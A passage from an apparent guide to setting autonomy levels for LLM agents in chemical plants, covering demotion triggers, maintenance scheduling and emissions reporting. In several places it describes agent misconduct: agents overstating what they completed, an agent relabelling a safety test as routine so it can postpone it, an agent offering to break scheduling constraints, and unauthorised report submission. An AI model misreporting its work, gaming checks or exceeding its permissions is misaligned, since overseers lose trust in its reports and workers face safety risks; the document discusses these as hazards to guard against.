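When the company grants a permission, it should write down the triggers for lowering the band, because after an incident the people who depend on the agent will have reasons to explain the problem away.

| Trigger | Example for the trim valve | What happens at once | What restores Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4 wrong moves in the last 200 | The agent drops to Recommend | Engineers fix the cause and complete a new clean run |
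| Near miss | A failed sensor misleads the agent, and an operator steps in just before the batch spoils | The agent drops to Observe | The process safety manager signs the investigation |
| Changed process | The plant starts making a different solvent | The agent returns to shadow mode | The agent repeats the later steps for the new product |
| Changed model | The supplier replaces the LLM | The new version starts with the offline test | The new version completes the sequence |
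| Absent reviewer | Nobody is free to check the agent's moves | The valve stays where it is and the main controller carries on | The reviewer returns |

An error-rate trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose the company accepts one wrong move in 200 (0.5%) and demotes the agent after four wrong moves in five weeks. An agent that meets the accepted rate would still be demoted by chance in about 2% of five-week periods. If the error rate rose to 3%, the trigger would catch it within five weeks about 85% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more problems but cause more false alarms. A single near miss is enough for demotion because five weeks is far too long to wait after a dangerous error.

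A reviewer's absence matters even when the agent is at Act. The agent is allowed to move the trim valve on the assumption that someone can correct a wrong move before the batch spoils. Lowering the agent to Recommend wouldn't help, because nobody would be there to read the recommendations.

Lowering a band should be much easier than raising it. In the building trials, control was automatically taken from the AI if it broke a limit by more than the tolerable amount. Either DeepMind or Trane could also switch it off simply because they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. At the distillation column, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A written rule that any operator may stop the agent without permission would make those calls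 unnecessary, and the time saved could matter if the operator's worry was right.

The drop should cover every action affected by its cause. A failed temperature sensor affects both the trim valve and the main temperature setting, but it's no reason to stop the agent from updating the logbook. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that a company can return an agent to a lower level without reassessing what the agent is capable of when operating conditions change.

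### Who takes the work back

Lowering an agent's band gives work back to people, so the company needs enough staff to do it. Suppose an agent adjusts trim valves on ten reactors, making a total of 400 moves a week. If it drops to Recommend and an operator spends three minutes on each move, that adds 20 hours of work a week. A company that has already cut those staff hours will be under pressure to leave the agent at Act, even when the triggers require a lower band.

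Google and Trane could return to conventional automation, which needed little from the staff. The two buildings made this switch every other day because the controllers took turns. Taking the distillation column back from the AI is harder. Its staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation, but before the AI, normal operation meant experienced operators setting the valves by hand. A division director at ENEOS Materials listed the retirement of experienced staff among the industry's severe challenges, and the AI operates both valves at once, which the column's staff say one person can't do.

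Regular practice can preserve some of that skill, but only while the plant still employs people who have it. Before granting Act, the company should name the people who could take over on each shift, including nights and holidays, and have them run the process without the agent. If a shift has nobody who can do this and no conventional automation to fall back on, the agent should not have Act on that shift.

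## Example: maintenance scheduling

An invented chemical plant in Britain handles 600 work orders a week. Of these, 420 are routine jobs on non-critical equipment, such as greasing a conveyor bearing. Another 120 are repairs. The remaining 60 are safety-critical or statutory jobs, such as examining a boiler or testing a pressure trip, which shuts a vessel down when its pressure gets too high. The plant's figures are illustrative.

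The company wants an LLM agent to keep the schedule up to date when machines break down, parts arrive late or fitters call in sick. Reviewers rate ten actions separately, because the plant can easily undo some of them while others could kill someone. Aufait Technologies' suggestion that maintenance scheduling may reach the Act level is therefore too broad to use here.

### The ten actions

| Action | Undo window | Worst credible harm | Rule that applies | Maximum band | Reason |
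|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read condition data | Not needed | None from reading alone | Joint OT guidance: send data out of the OT network | Observe | Reading needs no more authority than this |
| Raise a notification | Until a planner responds | A planner wastes ten minutes | None specific | Act, up to 20 a day | No crew moves until a planner releases an order |
| Rank jobs | Until the planner's shift ends | An urgent repair waits a day | Company rule: safety jobs stay in date order | Act | The planner sees every repair that day, whatever its rank |
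| Draft a work order for a repair | Until the fitter starts | A fitter dismantles the only working pump | Company maintenance procedure | Decide | The planner can check the fault against the readings |
| Move a routine job within its tolerance | 14 days | A bearing wears out early | Manufacturer's service interval | Act | Staff can find and correct a bad move in about 5 days |
| Reserve or order parts | Until another job needs the part; 14 days for returns | The company pays for a part it can't use | Purchasing limit of £500 | Act for reservations and returnable parts up to £500; otherwise Decide | The cost of an error is small and known |
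| Assign a crew | Until the shift starts | An unqualified fitter gets hurt | Qualification rules for each job | Act for routine jobs; otherwise Decide | Software rejects anyone unqualified or already busy |
| Defer a safety-critical test | None once the due date passes | An explosion, because the trip has failed unnoticed | Statutory interval or the plant's safety procedure | Recommend | Nobody can undo the time the plant ran untested |
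| Isolate equipment | None once the fitter starts | A machine restarts and kills the fitter | Permit-to-work procedure | Observe | An incomplete list of valves can look complete |
| Stop a machine | None: production stops at once | A lost batch or a dangerous shutdown | Joint OT guidance on safety decisions | Recommend | An operator has to judge whether stopping is safer than running |

A notification reports a possible fault, while a work order sends a crew to fix it. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent that skips the notification and creates emergency maintenance orders when equipment readings reach a threshold. This saves time when the reading is right, but sensors can be faulty, so at this plant the planner or, at night, an on-call supervisor releases each order.

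The software can enforce such limits. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents can search verified maintenance records, but the only tool that lets them write anything creates proposals.

Ranking can stay in the Act band only while the planner gets through the whole queue each day. If repairs start to spill over into the next day, the agent's ranking determines which ones nobody looks at, so ranking should drop to the Recommend band.

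Isolating a machine means cutting off its power and closing its valves, then locking them so that nobody can restart it during the work. If the agent drew up the list of what to isolate, a fitter might spot a wrong valve on it but would be much less likely to spot a missing one. The person who issues the permit therefore draws up the list from the plant's drawings, and the agent only shows which locks are in place.

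Keeping the agent at Recommend for stopping machines doesn't remove any protection. The safety instrumented system and the operators' stop button work as before.

### Why a routine job can move and a safety test can't

Suppose the agent wrongly postpones greasing a conveyor bearing at 8:05 on a Friday morning, just after the planner has checked the latest moves. Nobody sees the change until 8:00 on Monday. The planner takes an hour to decide, and a crew greases the bearing within two days of that decision, about five days after the agent's mistake. Engineers expect no damage until at least 14 days after the due date, so the action passes the reversibility test even when a weekend delays the check.

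The same reasoning doesn't apply to a pressure trip. Restoring the original date in the calendar takes seconds, but it achieves nothing once that date has passed. A trip does nothing visible until the pressure rises, so it can fail without anyone noticing, and the test is how staff find out.

Suppose a trip fails at a rate of 0.02 a year and the plant tests it annually. The chance that it has failed is close to zero just after a test and about 0.02 just before the next one, so it averages 0.01. If the agent postpones the test by six months, the chance keeps rising from 0.02 to 0.03:

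average chance of a failed trip in the extra six months = (0.02 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.025

For those six months, the trip is two and a half times as likely as usual to fail when the plant needs it. Even if it passed its test in month 18 and the record looked fine, the workers would have spent half a year with less protection than the plant had promised them.

The Decide level would not limit the agent enough for deferring a test. Only the test can show whether the trip works, so the person releasing the deferral has nothing independent to check. At the Recommend level, the agent can tell the process safety manager that the test clashes with a production run and suggest a weekend crew, an earlier date or a short shutdown, and the manager then chooses what to do.

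The law also limits deferrals. Britain's regulations on lifting equipment require a thorough examination every six months for equipment that lifts people, and every 12 months for most other lifting machines, unless a competent person's examination scheme sets different intervals. For pressure systems such as boilers, a written scheme sets the interval, and the user can postpone an examination only once. The competent person must agree in writing, the delay must cause no danger, and the user must notify the enforcing authority before the due date. An agent can't agree to a postponement on behalf of the user or the competent person.

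If the scheduling software enforces these latest dates as fixed limits, the agent could have a higher autonomy band for bringing a test forward, because doing so mainly takes up labour and production time.

The agent also must not be able to edit the field that marks a job as safety-critical. Otherwise, it could relabel a trip test as routine and then move the test at the Act level, and the software would not flag the move.

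### The approvals left for the planner

If a planner had to approve all 600 orders, there would be 120 each working day. At 5 minutes for most orders and 10 for safety-critical or statutory ones, this would take 11 hours. With the maximum bands in the table, the planner's day looks like this:

| Approval | Per week | Per day | Minutes each | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair orders | 120 | 24 | 5 | 120 |
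| Safety-critical or statutory orders | 60 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Routine jobs that need to move beyond their tolerance | 20 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Parts that cost too much or can't go back | 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 210 | 42 | | 270 |

One release can cover a repair's date, parts and crew if the screen shows all three. This excludes proposals to defer a safety test, which go to the process safety manager.

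One planner can handle the approvals on an average day. They take four and a half hours of an eight-hour shift, at just over five an hour, which is below the ceiling of six to 12 an hour borrowed from alarm management. The planner needs the remaining time for work such as talking to production and checking the agent's overnight moves, and so couldn't also do a second full-time job.

The planner has more to approve on Mondays. If faults arise evenly through the week, the agent drafts about 17 repair orders a day, so three days' worth will be waiting on Monday. The planner then has 69 approvals, which take six and three-quarter hours. The company could give Monday's statutory orders to a second person, or have the weekend supervisor release some repairs. It also needs a deputy for holidays, because 42 decisions a day quickly become a backlog.

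### Predicting a failure and choosing a date

Vendors often sell "predictive maintenance" as one product, but it involves two tasks. A predictor estimates how likely a machine is to fail by a certain date, and a scheduler decides what to do about it. An agent that predicts failures well can still schedule maintenance badly.

CISA and ASD's ACSC show both tasks in an example assessment for an industrial generator. The company in the example wants 30 days' warning of potential failures, 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a measure of how productively equipment runs. The agencies label the example as fictional, so these figures are targets rather than measured results. The 30-day warning depends on the predictor, but the other three targets also depend on what the company does with the warning.

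The example requires false alarms to be rare. Suppose the plant monitors 1,000 machines, and 10 of them will fail in the next 30 days. A predictor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, or about 50. Only 9 of its 59 flags, or 15%, are real. If the agent drafted a repair for each flag, most of the repairs the planner was asked to approve would be for healthy machines.

The example lists premature replacement as the risk of poor predictions. A plant should also list missed failures, which could be much more expensive.

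Even a perfect probability doesn't determine the date. Suppose a pump has a 20% chance of failing before next month's planned stop. Repairing it at the stop costs £1,500, while stopping production specially this week costs £6,000. A breakdown would add £40,000:

- Repair now: £6,000
- Wait for the planned stop: £1,500 + 0.2 × £40,000 = £9,500

The plant should repair the pump now. If the pump has a standby, the prediction is the same, but a breakdown might add only £8,000, so waiting would cost £3,100 on average and would be the better choice. These sums only cover money, so the plant can't use them to weigh a cheaper date against a higher risk of injury.

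Some agents handle both tasks. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an IBM agent developed with real data from 11 chillers, which cool water for buildings. It uses separate functions to predict future work orders, recommend orders in response to alerts, and suggest which orders to bundle so that a crew can do them together. Bundling saves labour, but at the invented plant it could also delay a safety test. If the agent postpones a trip test by three weeks to combine it with a pump repair, a planner who is thinking about the pump could approve the delay without noticing it. The software should therefore move the repair to the test's date or leave the two jobs separate.

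### How well agents do this work

The newest models are good at building predictors, though not dependably so. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, batteries and wind turbines. An agent had two hours to build a program that estimated wear, faults or remaining life from the data of some machines. The researchers then ran the program on machines, or in some cases operating conditions, that the agent had never seen. They scored it by how much of a simple baseline's error it removed:

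score = 100 × max(0, 1 − program's error / baseline's error)

GPT-6 Astra scored 43 on average, followed by Kimi K3 (40), DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (36) and GPT-6 Luna (31). Only six of 30 implementations of published methods beat Astra's own designs.

However, the average doesn't fully reflect the worst results, because a program can't score below zero. Five of Astra's 58 programs were worse than the baseline. When the researchers let scores go down to −100, Astra's average fell to 34 and Kimi K3 moved into first place, though their difference was within the noise. Two runs of the same agent could differ by more than 30 points on one dataset. A plant should therefore set aside data from some of its own machines and test each predictor on that data before using it.

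Plants that can't send data off site have fewer options. Qwen3.6, a model small enough to run on a single workstation, scored 14 and failed to deliver a working program in 17 of 58 runs.

Other benchmarks test whether agents can answer maintenance questions. IBM's main one is *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Its 141 tasks include finding past faults, forecasting energy use and recommending work orders. They use sensor data and 11 years of work orders from a simulated version of a data centre's cooling equipment. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks, according to an AI judge. Llama 4 Maverick went from 59% to 66% after the researchers let its component agents ask for clarification.

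Two smaller models did well on questions about sensors but completed only 2 and 7 of the 36 work-order tasks. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that failures cluster around counting across documents, combining data from several sources and tracing how equipment is connected. A scheduler needs to do all three, for example to find out how often someone has postponed a job.

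*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 99 tasks covering eight kinds of equipment. Human scorers found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%. In most failures, the agent took correct steps in the wrong order. Completion was 84% on familiar tasks but 43% when the agent had to go from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors without preparation. None of the tasks covered pumps.

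Li and colleagues note that industrial studies typically cite about 85% accuracy as a precondition for unsupervised operation. Using one threshold for every action makes little sense. At 85% accuracy, an agent that handled the plant's 420 routine jobs each week would get 63 wrong. The plant might tolerate that many errors in notifications, but not in crew assignments.

A supplier's position on a leaderboard is also weak evidence. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AssetOpsBench contest with 149 teams, which compared rankings on public and hidden tasks. For planning, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the public ranking was fairly informative. For carrying out tasks, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, which are too few to show that the public ranking was useless, but the result gives a buyer no reason to rely on that ranking.

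#### Choosing the schedule

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can run a live maintenance schedule better than a planner. Only seven of the PHMForge tasks involve weighing the costs and benefits of maintenance, and the predictor tests involve no scheduling.

Conventional software is a strong alternative to an agent for this part. *Optimisation of Aircraft Maintenance Schedules* (2025) tested an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best schedules and keeps the improvements, on 60 invented problems, running each ten times. Some runs with tight constraints left work orders unassigned, but the best run for each problem assigned all the work to qualified staff in the time available. The algorithm does not yet deal with last-minute absences or urgent new jobs, which the plant's agent is meant to handle.

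An LLM can also write the scheduling rule and leave ordinary software to apply it. In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (2026), LLM agents developed a rule for scheduling production and driverless vehicles in a simulated factory. The rule beat every comparison rule in all 100 random versions of the simulation, and kept its advantage when the researchers added equipment faults. This is good evidence for the method in one simulated factory, but maintenance crews have constraints that vehicles don't. This design would also be easier for a plant to govern, because engineers can test a fixed rule before anyone uses it.

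The agent should not be able to rewrite the constraints. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) compares two agents that set school start times. When a user asked for one school to start at 9:30, the agent with fixed tools could not break the rule that every school needs a start time. The other agent could edit the underlying code, and it offered to leave some schools without a start time. It was open about this, and the user could refuse. A maintenance agent at Act with the same freedom could fit the work into a crowded week by leaving out a safety test.

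A sensible division of work for this plant would have a tested predictor estimate the risk and a conventional optimiser choose the dates. The LLM agent would read messages and free-text fault reports, turn them into requests for the optimiser, and explain the result to the planner.

#### Results from real sites

The closest thing to a field result comes from an IBM system that advises on equipment condition. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it on about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites. The system combines work orders, meter readings and known failure modes to recommend maintenance, but it takes no action itself, so it falls in the Recommend band.

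Practitioners told the researchers that reviewing one asset by hand takes about 20 to 30 minutes, while the system needs 15 to 30 seconds. At 25 minutes each, 1,500 manual reviews would take 625 hours, compared with about nine for the system. Someone still has to check the system's advice, but if that took five minutes per asset, or 125 hours in total, the system would still save about 490 hours. The manual figure comes from discussions rather than timed work, and the comparison doesn't show whether the machines broke down less often.

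The system also compares the LLM's verdict on each asset with one from fixed rules. The two verdicts agreed about 70% of the time when the LLM had only a general instruction, and about 90% when the instruction included the rules. Where the company already has a clear rule, it should use that rule to make the decision and the LLM to explain the evidence. Staff overrode the system mainly because of local knowledge or upcoming operational changes.

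The available savings figures come from predictive maintenance, not from agents choosing schedules. Guerin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chambi and others in which AI-based predictive maintenance at an underground mine cut maintenance costs by 8% and raised equipment availability by 10%. This supports using AI for prediction, but to measure the effect of agent scheduling, the invented plant would have to compare its own downtime and overdue jobs before and after the agent starts. Ideally, it would also compare them with those in a similar production area where planners still schedule by hand.

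### How it goes wrong

#### Repeated deferrals

Each move can be within its tolerance while the job drifts far beyond it. Suppose the agent may move a greasing job by up to seven days, and the software measures each move from the job's current date:

| Move | Old date | New date | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | 8 March | Within tolerance |
| 2 | 8 March | 14 March | Within tolerance |
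| 3 | 14 March | 20 March | Within tolerance |
| 4 | 20 March | 26 March | Within tolerance |

The job is now 24 days late, well past the 14 days after which engineers expect damage. A planner who samples individual moves will find nothing wrong with any of them. The software should measure every move from the original due date and list assets by the number of moves and the days since someone last did the job. Ordinary software should do the counting, since LLMs have trouble with it.

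This problem can also develop slowly, without any job becoming overdue. If a crew always does a four-weekly job a week late, and the system counts the next four weeks from the day they finish, the interval becomes five weeks. The bearing gets grease about 10 times a year instead of 13, while the log shows every job as completed within tolerance. Reviewers can find this by comparing the number of jobs completed in a year with the number in the maintenance plan.

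#### Bad sensor data

A stuck vibration sensor can make a failing pump look healthy, so the agent ranks its repair last. In the records, the readings stay the same to the last decimal place for days, which is implausible for a running pump. Later, the records show an emergency repair on a pump that the agent had recently rated as healthy.

If a sensor instead reads too high, the agent keeps drafting repair orders for the same pump, and fitters keep closing them with "no fault found". Those notes are useful only if fitters write them. *Plant Memory* points out that maintenance records rarely show why equipment failed or what actually fixed it, so the plant should make the fitter choose a cause before closing an order.

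The agent also needs a way to report that it can't tell. In one *AssetOpsBench* task, the agent has to forecast a chiller's energy use for the coming week, but the recent power readings are all zero because the chiller was off. The agent should report that there isn't enough data for a forecast. An agent that has to give every machine a priority would have to make up a priority when it lacks the data. In IBM's field evaluation, a substantial share of assets fell into a "not enough data" category, which is better than false confidence as long as someone then fixes the data.

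#### Double-booked crews

Suppose the agent and a planner both see at 9:55 that a fitter is free from 10:00 to 12:00, and each books her for a different job. Each work order is valid on its own, so the conflict shows up only when someone sorts the bookings by fitter and looks for overlapping times. If nobody does, one job starts late, or the timesheet shows her working on two machines at once.

The booking system can prevent this by checking again as it writes each entry and refusing the second one. This has to be a hard constraint, because optimisers may break softer ones. *A Recommendation System-Based Framework for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Timetabling Rescheduling* (2026), which covers preventive maintenance, separates constraints that a schedule must never break from those it may break for a penalty. It puts the limit on staff working hours in the second group.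 That may be reasonable for an extra half hour, but a plant should make legal limits on working time and rest hard constraints, along with the rules on qualifications and double bookings.

The plant should take all of this evidence from the maintenance system's own records, not from the agent's account of its work. Patel and colleagues found 122 cases, across 881 recorded runs, in which an agent overstated what it had completed. If the agent reports that it has moved a job and booked a new crew, but the booking failed, the schedule will show a job with nobody assigned to it. A nightly check for unassigned jobs would catch this before the morning shift starts.

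## Example: regulatory reporting

A hypothetical chemicals company runs one plant in the United States and another in the European Union. Each burns natural gas, emits about 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂) a year and must file an annual emissions report. The company wants an LLM agent to do as much of this work as it safely can. Producing the report involves at least eight actions, but Aufait Technologies treats it as one when it suggests that a reporting agent may stay at Recommend for a long time.

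| Action | Maximum band | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collect meter readings and invoices | Act | The agent copies data and can't change the originals |
| Check for gaps and odd values | Act | A false flag costs an engineer a few minutes |
| Estimate missing values | Act for gaps of up to 6 hours, and 40 hours a year in total; otherwise Decide | A fixed procedure sets the formula, and the cap limits the error |
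| Choose a calculation method | Recommend | The choice can change the total, and the law restricts it |
| Draft the report | Decide | The environmental manager can check the figures against their sources before accepting the draft |
| Certify the report | Recommend | A named person has to vouch for the contents |
| Submit the report | Decide | Other people may start to rely on it at once |
| Correct a filed report | Recommend | Someone has to judge whether the error is real and what the law requires |

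For certification, Recommend means the agent can list unresolved problems and suggest signing or waiting, but has no access to the signature. For submission, the agent may send only the exact file that the official has signed. If the regulator's website combines signing and sending in one step, the official does both.

### Calculating the emissions

For a plant that burns one fuel, the basic calculation is short:

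emissions = energy in the fuel × emission factor × oxidation factor

The emission factor is the CO₂ released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that actually burns, here taken as 1. The EU plant uses 7,130 terajoules (TJ) of gas a year, and each terajoule releases 56.1 tonnes of CO₂:

7,130 × 56.1 × 1 ≈ 400,000 tonnes

Suppose the gas meter fails for 175 hours, or 2% of the year, and the database stores the missing readings as zeros. The recorded energy falls to 6,987 TJ and the calculated emissions to 392,000 tonnes, which is 8,000 tonnes too low. Recalculating the total won't reveal the error, because the arithmetic is correct. Comparing the gas and steam measurements will reveal it, because the boilers can't have made steam for a week without gas.

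An agent that runs this comparison every hour could report the dead meter on the first day. If a fitter replaced it within 24 hours, the gap would cover about 1,100 tonnes of emissions instead of 8,000. Waiting for a person to approve each check would only delay the repair.

Filling the gap needs more care, because several replacement values can look reasonable, such as the average of the hours before and after or last year's figure for the same week. The US rule on general reporting duties, *What are the general monitoring, reporting, recordkeeping and verification requirements* (in eCFR, the US government's online code of federal regulations), requires plants to follow the missing-data procedure for their type of source and report how many hours they used it for each measurement. EU monitoring rules call for a conservative estimate, one that is unlikely to understate emissions.

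The agent can therefore apply a set formula to short gaps, as long as it marks every estimated value. With the 40-hour cap, the error would be at most about 1,800 tonnes even if every estimate were zero. For a longer gap, an engineer compares the agent's estimate with the gas supplier's invoices before releasing it.

Choosing a method gives the agent more influence over the total. A plant might be able to use a standard emission factor or one from laboratory tests of its gas, and the two could easily differ by 2%. The US rule requires a plant to use the same method throughout the reporting period unless the company explains the change in writing. An EU plant has to follow a monitoring plan that its regulator has approved. The agent can point out that a different method might be better, but the environmental manager has to choose the method and defend it.

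### The US rules at the end of 2026

The American plant reports under the federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which covers about 8,200 large emitters (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). In September 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the program, proposed to abolish most of it. If the EPA adopted the proposal unchanged, no industry would have to report its 2025 emissions (EPA, 2025).

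EPA had not adopted the proposal by November 2026, so the duty to report remains. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) gives the deadlines as 10 March 2027 for 2025 emissions and 31 March 2027 for 2026 emissions. EPA said that it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and that its reporting software was not ready. Two environmental groups have challenged the latest delay in court, so the dates could move again.

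An agent that searches for the deadline for reporting 2025 greenhouse gas data could find four dates. The original deadline was 31 March 2026. In 2025 EPA proposed moving it to 10 June 2026. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) announced 30 October instead, and in October the agency moved it to March 2027. A copy of the federal rule that the agent saved in July 2026 would have been out of date three months later. A compliance officer should confirm the deadline and enter it as a fixed value that the agent can't change.

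Repeal would not necessarily end the plant's reporting. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) counts at least nine state programmes that use parts of the federal rules. California refers to versions of those rules from particular dates, so its requirements would survive a repeal. New Jersey's rule for gas utilities doesn't specify a version and could become obsolete. Colorado kept its October 2026 deadline and produced its own forms when EPA's software wasn't ready. The company therefore needs a record of which version of which rule applies to each plant, and a lawyer should approve any change to that record.

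### Why a person certifies

Large US plants usually also need an operating permit under the Clean Air Act. The permit rule, 40 CFR 70.5(d) (eCFR, *Permit applications*), requires a responsible official, normally a senior manager, to certify that each application, report and compliance certification is true, accurate and complete, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". A separate rule for the annual greenhouse-gas report requires a signed certification from the company's designated representative.

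An agent can do much of the work behind a reasonable inquiry, such as tracing each figure to a meter or an invoice. But the belief has to be the official's own, and an official who hasn't looked at the evidence has little basis for it. The permit rule doesn't list which checks are enough.

The certification for hazardous-waste permits, reproduced by FindLaw, is more specific. The signer states that a system exists to ensure that "qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate the information", and claims to have consulted the people who manage the system or gathered the data. The Code of Federal Regulations (2000) has nearly the same wording for water permits, with a warning about fines and imprisonment.

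An agent probably does not count as qualified personnel. If it gathers and evaluates everything, the official may also find that nobody at the plant can answer questions about the figures. The company should keep an engineer who knows the data well enough to answer such questions, even if the agent does most of the routine work.

US rules on electronic signatures are another reason not to give the agent the official's login. Under 40 CFR Part 3 (*Cross-Media Electronic Reporting*, eCFR), a signature device such as a password must belong to one individual, and it is compromised if any other person can use it. An agent isn't a person, so this wording doesn't directly settle whether giving it the password breaks the rule. But if colleagues can instruct the agent to sign, they can use the official's signature too.

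The official would also have trouble disowning the result, because under the same rule, proof that someone used the device is enough to establish that its owner intended to sign. EPA's *Signature Validation* adds that systems receiving reports need procedures to revoke or reject compromised credentials, so the company could lose access shortly before a deadline.

When someone submits a signed document, a state reporting system must send an acknowledgement to at least one address that doesn't share the submitting account's access controls. The company should make sure the agent can't read or delete messages at that address, so that a person will find out if the agent submits a report without permission.

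#### Liability for false statements

Two federal laws are particularly relevant: 18 U.S.C. 1001, which covers false statements to the federal government in general, and 42 U.S.C. 7413(c)(2), which is part of the Clean Air Act. Both apply to people who knowingly give false information, so an honest calculation error is not a crime under either.

An official who signs an unread draft is in a weaker position. Even if every figure is right, the official knows they didn't make the reasonable inquiry they claimed to have made. The signature doesn't protect the public either, because nobody has checked the figures. The drug manufacturer that received a warning letter over AI-generated specifications had a similar problem.

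The company can't assume the agent's supplier will take the blame. Under an EPA rule on engine testing, anyone who gives information to someone else to submit is as responsible for it as if they had submitted it themselves (J. J. Keller Compliance Network, 2023). That rule doesn't apply to a chemical plant's annual report, but a company that relies on a supplier's agent should expect regulators to take a similar view.

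### Verification and the cost of an error

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, the EU plant must surrender one allowance for each tonne of CO₂ it emits. An independent, accredited verifier checks the annual report by 31 March, and the plant surrenders its allowances by 30 September.

Verification may still miss the failed meter. For a plant that emits no more than 500,000 tonnes a year, the EU rules set the threshold for a material error at 5%, which is 20,000 tonnes here. The meter's error is 8,000 tonnes, or 2%. The company has to correct the error if the verifier finds it, but a verifier who plans checks around a 5% threshold could easily overlook it.

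The US program has no equivalent verifier. EPA reviews the reports itself, compares them with other evidence and audits some plants. New York is introducing independent verification for some companies. Mondaq's *New York Implements Greenhouse Gas Reporting For 2026* gives 1 December 2027 as the date for the first verification statements. However, the state has since said it won't enforce the June 2027 deadline for the underlying reports until the end of that year.

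The financial cost of the error depends mainly on when someone finds it. Allowance prices change daily, so the example assumes €75 each:

8,000 × €75 = €600,000

Each €10 change in the price changes this by €80,000. The EU's penalty for failing to surrender enough allowances is €100 a tonne, or €800,000 for 8,000 tonnes, before adjustment for inflation. A company that pays the penalty must still surrender the missing allowances.

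| What happens | Missing allowances | EU penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects the report and surrenders 400,000 allowances by 30 September | €600,000 | None |
| The company surrenders 392,000, as in its verified report, and the regulator finds the error after 30 September | €600,000 | The €100 penalty doesn't apply, but national penalties may |
| The corrected report shows 400,000 tonnes, but the company surrenders only 392,000 by the deadline | €600,000 | €800,000 before inflation |

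The second row follows a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the German sugar producer Nordzucker (C-148/14). The court decided that the automatic penalty doesn't apply to a company that surrendered enough allowances to match its verified report, even if the regulator later finds that the report understated emissions. EU countries can still impose their own penalties for the inaccurate report.

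The plant owed the €600,000 of allowances anyway, so they aren't really a cost of the error. If the company instead overstated its emissions by 2%, it would surrender €600,000 of allowances that it didn't owe and would have to try to get them back.

### Why an amendment doesn't undo a filing

Safin and Balta put completed filings at their highest level of agency because reversing one requires a formal cancellation or appeal. Companies can amend most emissions reports, however, and the US greenhouse-gas program is more flexible. EPA's *What must I do if I discover a substantive error* (2016) gives a company 45 days from discovering a substantive error to submit a revised report, and the company can ask for 30 more. An error is substantive if it affects the reported quantity of emissions or prevents anyone from validating the data. There is no minimum size, so the 8,000 tonnes would count.

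If EPA raises a possible error, the company also has 45 days to investigate and either correct the report or show that no correction is necessary, according to EPA. For permit applications, the company must correct a mistake promptly after learning of it.

An agent makes it harder to tell when the 45 days start. Suppose the agent flags the dead meter on 1 May, after the company has filed, and the environmental manager first reads the flag on 20 June. If the flag counts as discovery, the deadline passed five days before the manager read it. EPA's guidance doesn't settle this, so the company should count from the date of the flag and make sure someone reads such flags every week.

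Amending a report also doesn't withdraw the first figure from people who have already used it. EPA has used these reports to compile the national emissions inventory. Businesses told the agency that they rely on the program to comply with foreign laws and to show customers that their products have low emissions. EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) used the reported figures to assign responsibility for climate change. If a customer has already chosen the plant's solvent because of its reported emissions, a revised report won't cancel the contract.

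The result of the reversibility test therefore depends on the consequence being considered. The EU plant has 183 days, from 31 March to 30 September, to correct the number of allowances it surrenders, which is probably enough if someone compares the gas meter with the invoices every month. But when other people rely on the figure, the effects may be irreversible from the day they first use it. That is a good reason to have a person release the report, even if the company can easily send an amendment.

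### How accurate LLMs are at this work

Studies of financial filings and tax returns offer the closest evidence, though both differ from emissions reports. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 537 questions that financial analysts might answer from company filings. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right. The questions range from finding a figure to building a financial model, so the score doesn't measure extraction alone.

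*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the calculation step. It gave models all the information they needed to calculate simplified US personal tax returns. Even the best models got fewer than a third of the returns right. They misused tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility. A similar mistake in an emissions report would be taking the emission factor from the wrong row of a table.

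Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The company can test this by running the agent on its reports from the last five years, for which it has verified answers. The test should include years with meter failures, since an agent could reproduce four years without failures perfectly and still record a week of missing readings as zero.

If the agent extracts 1,200 values from invoices and meter logs and gets 99% right, about 12 are wrong. Ordinary software can catch many of these errors by checking units and comparing the monthly figures with the supplier's annual total. It should also do the emissions calculation, because a fixed program applies the same formula every time. The LLM is more useful for reading invoices in different formats and explaining why this year's total differs from last year's.

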